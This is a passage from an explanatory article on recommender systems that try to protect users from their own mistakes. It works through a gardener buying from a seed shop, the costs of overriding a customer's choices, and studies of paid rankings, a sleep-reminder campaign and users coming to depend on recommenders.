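If a shopper chooses correctly among three options 70% of the time, she must choose correctly between two at least 84% of the time for the method to help. Das says he had no suitable data to test the theory and hopes to run an experiment. So nobody yet knows whether real shoppers choose between two options accurately enough to make up for the extra steps.

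On longer lists, comparing kits in pairs also creates a new kind of position bias, because a kit introduced earlier has to win more comparisons. With ten kits and $q = 0.95$, a kit in the first pair has to win nine. If it is the best kit, the customer ends up with it $0.95^9$, or 63%, of the time. If the shop saves it for last, it only has to win once, and the figure rises to 95%. A shop that wanted to sell a mediocre but profitable kit could therefore introduce it last. A protective system would have to randomise the order, or use its best estimate of the customer's preferences to decide which kit comes last.

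Showing customers two options at a time would reduce mistakes caused by overlooking an option, but it could also lead them to give too much weight to the most prominent attribute, as people may have done in the health experiments. Customers may also lack the patience for it, since many people abandoned the two-option questions in the leisure-app study.

The table lists what each method needs and the improvements that tests have found.

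| Method | What it needs | What it has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Model the error | Records of what people saw and chose, plus a theory of how they make mistakes | Prediction of human choices; outcomes only in simulation (De Peuter and colleagues) |
| Train on ideal preferences | Survey answers from a sample of users | How far readers felt better off and thought their time well spent, after one article (Khambatta and colleagues) |
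| Use later behaviour | A long record of visits, and the assumption that impulses fade faster than real value | Estimates of value for synthetic users (Agarwal and colleagues) |
| Discourage long sessions | A rule for when a session is too long | Addiction-like behaviour among simulated users (Livella and colleagues) |
| Aim at an outcome | An outcome the user cares about, and data on what leads to it | Investors' biases (D'Acunto and colleagues); clicks on vacancies and job applications, with no clear effect on hires (Bied and colleagues) |
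| Change the presentation | A way to identify misleading options and descriptions | Choices between gambles, when people saw the totals (Tversky and Kahneman); for pairs, theory only (Das) |

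## What do protective recommendations cost?

Every method of protecting customers will sometimes misjudge them, so a shop that corrects mistaken choices will also overrule some that were right. Suppose the gardener picks an expensive pair of secateurs. The seed shop's model flags her choice as a possible reaction to a crossed-out price, but she may have arthritis and need the softer grip. If the shop sells her a cheaper pair instead, it either saves her money or leaves her with a tool she can't use.

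Let $m$ be the probability that her choice is a mistake, $G$ what she gains if the shop corrects a mistake, and $L$ what she loses if it overrides a sound choice. Overriding her pays on average only if $mG$ is greater than $(1-m)L$, which means

$$m > \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

If $G = 2$ and $L = 6$, for example, the threshold is 6/8 = 0.75, so the shop has to be right about three customers for every one it gets wrong to break even. The threshold is much lower when a wrongful override does little harm. If two loans for the same greenhouse differ only in price, $L$ is close to zero, and even a small chance that the customer is mistaken justifies recommending the cheaper loan.

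### Gentler ways to intervene

The shop could move the expensive secateurs down the page without telling her, show a warning that the "sale" price has applied all year, or put the cheaper pair in her basket and let her switch back with one click. Suppose an intervention changes the choices of a share $a$ of the people who are making a mistake and a share $b$ of those who are choosing well. It also costs everyone $k$ in time and attention. The average gain is

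$$m\,a\,G - (1-m)\,b\,L - k.$$

The table still uses $G = 2$ and $L = 6$. The values of $a$ and $b$ are assumptions. $k$ is 0.1 for the warning and the default, and 0 for the other two.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Pays if $m$ exceeds | Gain at $m = 0.4$ | Gain at $m = 0.6$ | Gain at $m = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace her choice | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −2.80 | −1.20 | 1.20 |
| Silent re-ranking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
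| Warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Default she can change | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.46 | −0.18 | 0.38 | 1.22 |

Silent re-ranking is weaker than replacing her choice, but it has the same threshold because it affects good and bad choices equally. The warning and the default have lower thresholds because people with a good reason for their choice can ignore a warning or undo a default. If customers with arthritis searched harder for the right grip, silent re-ranking would also have a lower $b$ and therefore a lower threshold.

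The warning is the safest option when the shop is unsure, and the default does better once $m$ passes about 0.53. But a warning isn't worth reading if hardly anyone heeds it. If it changed only 5% of mistaken choices, it would gain at most 0.1 per person, which is also the value of the attention it takes to read. Warnings can be that weak. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, more than half of the people who saw a warning and labels still picked a sponsored book.

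The shop also has to estimate $m$, which is difficult when people dispute what counts as a mistake. Small errors matter near the threshold. If the shop thinks $m$ is 0.8 when it is really 0.7, it expects to gain 0.4 from each override but loses 0.4 instead. Silent re-ranking makes such errors hard to discover, because a customer who never sees the secateurs can't object. Customers who dismiss a warning or reverse a default leave some evidence that the shop may have been wrong.

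### Whose decision is it?

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still say the secateurs are the gardener's own business. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish two complaints this objection can contain. One is that a recommender makes a person less autonomous, for example by leading her to act on motives she doesn't recognise as her own, or by making her less responsive to reasons. The other is that it violates her right to be treated as someone who can run her own life.

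The two don't always go together. A website that runs a misleading campaign fails to respect its users even if they are too experienced to fall for it. A silent correction might help the gardener act on a preference she would endorse, and Bonicalzi and colleagues allow that nudges towards people's real interests may enhance their autonomy in the first sense. But the shop would still have made a decision for her without telling her. Adding a little to $L$ doesn't fully answer that complaint, because someone who sees it as a matter of rights won't accept a cheaper pair of secateurs as compensation.

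The best reply is that no ranking is neutral, because the shop, like the cafeteria director, has to put something first. Bonicalzi and colleagues similarly argue that people's decisions always depend on their surroundings, so it would be naive to imagine a self free of outside influence.

*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) provides some evidence for this. People chose from ranked lists of ten gambles, and the top gamble was the most common choice under both algorithms tested. They took it 45% of the time when the ranking served only their interests and 21% of the time when it also served a platform's. These figures don't cleanly measure the influence of position, because the first algorithm did put the best gamble at the top, so choosing it was partly good sense.

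The reply defeats one version of the objection, that a protective ranking interferes with a customer while an ordinary ranking doesn't. It doesn't show that the protective ranking is justified, because a merchant could use the same argument to defend putting the most profitable products first.

It also applies only to the order of the list. The shop has to put something at the top, but it doesn't have to remove the secateurs from the catalogue or hide its reasons for moving them. Some orders are easier for a customer to understand. Sorting by price affects what she buys, but she knows what the order means and can reverse it. A protective ranking that the shop labels, explains and lets her switch off would answer most of the objection, though she would then have to do some of the work herself.

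### How far ahead must a user look?

A user can also try to train a recommender by refusing what she doesn't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In this version of Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, the far-sighted system 2 decides whether to start on a recommended item, and the impulsive system 1 decides how long she stays. The algorithm is designed to maximize viewing time, and it infers what kind of user she is from which items she starts and which she refuses.

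Suppose the gardener's video app can show her cliffhangers or pruning lessons. A cliffhanger keeps her watching for 20 minutes on average and is worth 8 to her. A lesson keeps her watching for 10 minutes and is worth 10. Most other users prefer cliffhangers, so the app starts with those. It will switch to lessons only if it predicts that she will start fewer than half of the cliffhangers it offers, because above that rate cliffhangers bring in more minutes.

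If she refuses a cliffhanger, she gives up 8 now but can get better recommendations later. Let $\gamma$ be the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the current one. If she always accepts, she gets 8 every time, for a total of $8/(1-\gamma)$. If she refuses once and gets lessons from then on, her total is $10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is better only if $\gamma$ is greater than 0.8.

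Shirali expresses this as a horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. If $r_a$ is the value of the tempting item and $r_b$ the value of the better one, she should refuse only if

$$\text{horizon} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a} = \frac{10}{10 - 8} = 5.$$

She would have to look 10 recommendations ahead if cliffhangers were worth 9 to her, but only 2 if they were worth 5. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps watching the cliffhangers, which serves the app's aim instead of her own. When enough users share her tastes, the app may show lessons from the start, which avoids the problem.

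In this example, she has to refuse only one cliffhanger, so the horizon is not a count of refusals. One is enough because the algorithm starts with a correct model of how each kind of user behaves, and users who like cliffhangers never refuse them. A real system would probably need more evidence. If it needed ten refusals, the same calculation would give a horizon of about 45.

A "not interested" button can help. Let $c$ be the effort of pressing it and $q$ the viewing time of a lesson divided by that of a cliffhanger, here 10/20 = 0.5. For a small enough $c$, the required horizon becomes

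$$\frac{r_b - (q\,r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, this is 3.25 instead of 5. Her best strategy is to press the button whenever a cliffhanger appears and still watch just under half of them. This lets her identify herself without giving up all the enjoyment. She can't press it and then watch everything, because the app would keep sending cliffhangers. The button gives the app better information about her, but the app's objective is still minutes watched.

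Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them. The model also can't show whether real people would bother to press the button. On X, reports are far rarer than likes, but this is only weak evidence about feed controls because reporting a post is a more serious step than asking for fewer like it. If most people rarely give negative feedback, a shop can't assume that those who give none approve of its recommendations.

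In the model, only users who already look far ahead find it worthwhile to steer the recommender. The most impulsive users, who most need protection, are the least likely to make that effort. Controls alone would therefore best protect the users who least need protection, which is an argument for a protective default that users can change.

### Would people pay for a better ranking?

A user could leave control of the recommendations to someone else. Schleef traces this idea to 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian imagined shops and recommenders as separate businesses, with customers choosing whichever recommender suited them. This protects customers only if they can tell a good recommender from a bad one, and Schleef's experiment tested whether they can.

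The final sample was 284 people in the US. Participants first gave the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of a 50% chance of $10. An answer of $5 indicates risk neutrality, and a lower answer, such as $4, indicates risk aversion. Participants then chose gambles from 20 lists of ten, with possible prizes of $0, $5 and $10.

For ten lists, an algorithm ranked the gambles by how much they were worth to the participant. For the other ten, a "platform" algorithm gave equal weight to the participant's interests and to keeping the average payout low. The platform algorithm would show a cautious person safe gambles with low average payouts near the top, because they suited her taste and cost the platform little. Participants knew when the algorithm changed but not what either algorithm was designed to do.

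Participants did notice some difference, since they looked about two places further down the platform's lists. But the gambles they chose still paid $0.70 less on average. For a risk-neutral person, this was equivalent to losing a guaranteed $0.57 per round. People with strong feelings about risk lost much less, because the platform's algorithm matched gambles to those feelings while cutting the payouts.

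Each person then received $1 and could spend it to raise their chance of getting one algorithm or the other for a final ten lists. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost $0.02. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance to 100%, which was financially worthwhile only if the algorithms differed in value by more than $2. They never did, so anyone who cared only about money should have spent nothing.

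On average, people paid $0.14 for the better algorithm. That bought 7 percentage points, worth about $0.04 to a risk-neutral person. They took about 18 seconds per list under both algorithms, so the better one didn't save them time, which could have justified paying more. They may also have found the better lists less tiring or disliked the others.

What people paid for the better algorithm was almost unrelated to how much they gained from it. The most risk-seeking group paid the most, nearly $0.40 on average, although the algorithm was worth more to people with moderate risk preferences. The risk-seeking group was small, so its average is uncertain, but individuals who gained more didn't tend to pay more either. Schleef concludes that a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, though platforms might be able to charge for better recommendations.

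A fee would help the platform replace some of the income it loses by advising people well. Those losses could be substantial, since readers accepted fewer recommendations based on their ideals than on their inclinations. But the people who paid might not be the ones who needed protection. The platform would also have a reason to keep the free ranking bad, because improving it would make the paid one harder to sell.

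Schleef argues that real shopping should be harder, since the gambles differed only in their odds. But it is easier in one respect, because a customer can learn over months that a shop keeps selling her things she doesn't use, while the participants had only ten rounds with each algorithm and learned their bonus at the end. Telling participants what each algorithm was designed to do might also have changed what they paid, but the experiment didn't test that.

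### A campaign that trained the feed

Even if users accept protective content, the recommender may learn the wrong thing from their reaction. A large Chinese video platform asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. In 2022, it tested the clips on a random tenth of its users for about a week. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the test in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

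The platform added a bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. and removed it for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 treatment users with 100,000 control users. About 18% of the treatment users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control users. Each person's feed shows about 400 videos a day, so the bonus changed only a tiny part of it.

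During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign and its bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders, which were meant to send viewers to bed, revealed a taste that the recommender had missed. If it had rarely shown someone celebrity videos, it had little chance to learn that she liked them. When a reminder showed her one and she watched it, the system updated its estimate of her preferences and sent her more entertainment, which could keep her up.

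The changes in people's feeds fit this account fairly well. After the campaign, the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9% (from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%) and the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos generally gained the most. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking bonus didn't affect, stayed the same, so users hadn't simply come to like the whole app more.

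But the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of gaming videos, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that users like celebrities. Luo and colleagues also can't rule out that the clips worked as advertisements for the platform. The experiment shows convincingly that the campaign backfired, but they inferred why from the pattern of results, since they didn't observe the recommender's internal updates.

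They didn't measure whether users were better or worse off. Some may have enjoyed the extra videos enough to make up for the lost sleep, but the campaign failed by its own standard.

The seed shop could make the same mistake by showing the gardener an article about the dangers of credit. If she reads it to the end, a model trained on reading time may treat that as interest in credit and show her the shop's card more often. The shop could leave responses to protective messages out of the training data. It should also withhold the messages from a randomly chosen group of customers and compare them with the other customers for months, because a protective message can change recommendations long after the shop stops showing it.

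### Forgetting how to choose

A recommender that works well can still disadvantage its users if they stop learning what they like. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, simulated this with film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset. They took 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and set aside 20 of each person's films for testing.

They compared two kinds of simulated user. An independent user has uncertain beliefs about how much she values features such as originality or a good soundtrack. She draws one plausible set of tastes from those beliefs, picks the film that suits it best, and updates her beliefs after watching. A dependent user updates her beliefs in the same way but always watches what the recommender picks.

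Success is measured by regret, which here is the difference in stars between the best film in the test set and the film chosen. Suppose a viewer would give 5 stars to the best film, 4.5 to the one the recommender picks, and 4 to the one she would pick herself. Her regret is 0.5 if she follows the recommender and 1 if she chooses alone. Rafieian and Zuo call the second figure counterfactual regret because it measures how she would do if the recommender disappeared.

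The recommender chose better films than the independent user, even when the researchers gave that user accurate knowledge of her own tastes from the start. She could judge a film beforehand only by its average rating and 50 descriptive tags, while the recommender could use patterns in thousands of other people's ratings. Relying on it is therefore rational for her. The benefit was largest for people with moderately unusual tastes. People with mainstream tastes could already use the average ratings, and the recommender had too few similar users to help those with very unusual tastes.

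However, dependent users learned less about their own tastes, and when they had to choose alone, they did worse than people who had always chosen for themselves. Rafieian and Zuo worry that this makes dependent users easier to manipulate. It would also be a problem for a protective system, which may need to ask a customer what she would ideally want. If she has learned little about her own tastes, her answer will be less reliable.

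The simulation suggests withholding some recommendations as a remedy. When the recommender was unavailable at random 30% of the time, users learned to choose alone nearly as well as the independent users did, and their films remained almost as good as those of users who always followed it. The shop might do better still by deciding deliberately when to withhold advice. Like the navigation app that shows when its estimate is uncertain, it could leave close decisions to the gardener, since a poor choice would then do her little harm.

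The researchers used ratings from real people but modeled the learning, assuming that users update their beliefs correctly after each film and that their tastes never change. Real viewers might learn less from choosing films on their own, or learn more from a recommender that explains its picks. The result concerns dependence on any good recommender, so it would also apply to a descriptive system that people trust.

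### More surprises or fewer?

Proponents of normative advice hope it will increase serendipity, or welcome surprises. If a recommender that models the gardener's reasons infers that she wants flowers for the bees, it can suggest borage, even though she has only bought vegetables.

That depends on the standard the system applies. If many people say they would ideally read about personal finance, a system trained on those answers may give them all the same sensible articles. Ranking by stated preferences seemed to widen the range of viewpoints in one of the two news studies described earlier and narrow it in the other. Neither study measured serendipity, and a varied feed can still be full of things a person already knows or doesn't want.

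A cautious system may also screen out unfamiliar options. Uğurel and Yabe's rule recommends an outing only if it is likely enough to be worth the trip. Suppose the gardener could visit a nursery she knows or a garden she has never heard of, each with an expected net benefit of 5. The system has good information about the nursery, so the standard deviation is 5 and there is an 84% chance that she will be glad she went. For the unknown garden, the standard deviation is 10 and the chance is 69%. With a threshold of 80%, the system will never suggest the garden, although it is just as good on average and much more likely to delight her.

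If Luo and colleagues are right about the cause, the sleep campaign shows that an unusual recommendation can uncover a taste the system had missed. But it did so by showing people something the ranking would have left out, which a descriptive recommender can do too. The campaign's after-effects also favoured games over books, art and music, which is not what supporters of normative advice have in mind.

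The seed shop could test whether normative advice adds anything by randomly assigning customers to its usual ranking, the usual ranking with a few unfamiliar plants mixed in, or a ranking based on considered preferences. At the end of the season, it could ask them which plants they were glad to have grown but would never have looked for. If the second and third groups named about the same number of plants, the benefit would be due to variety.
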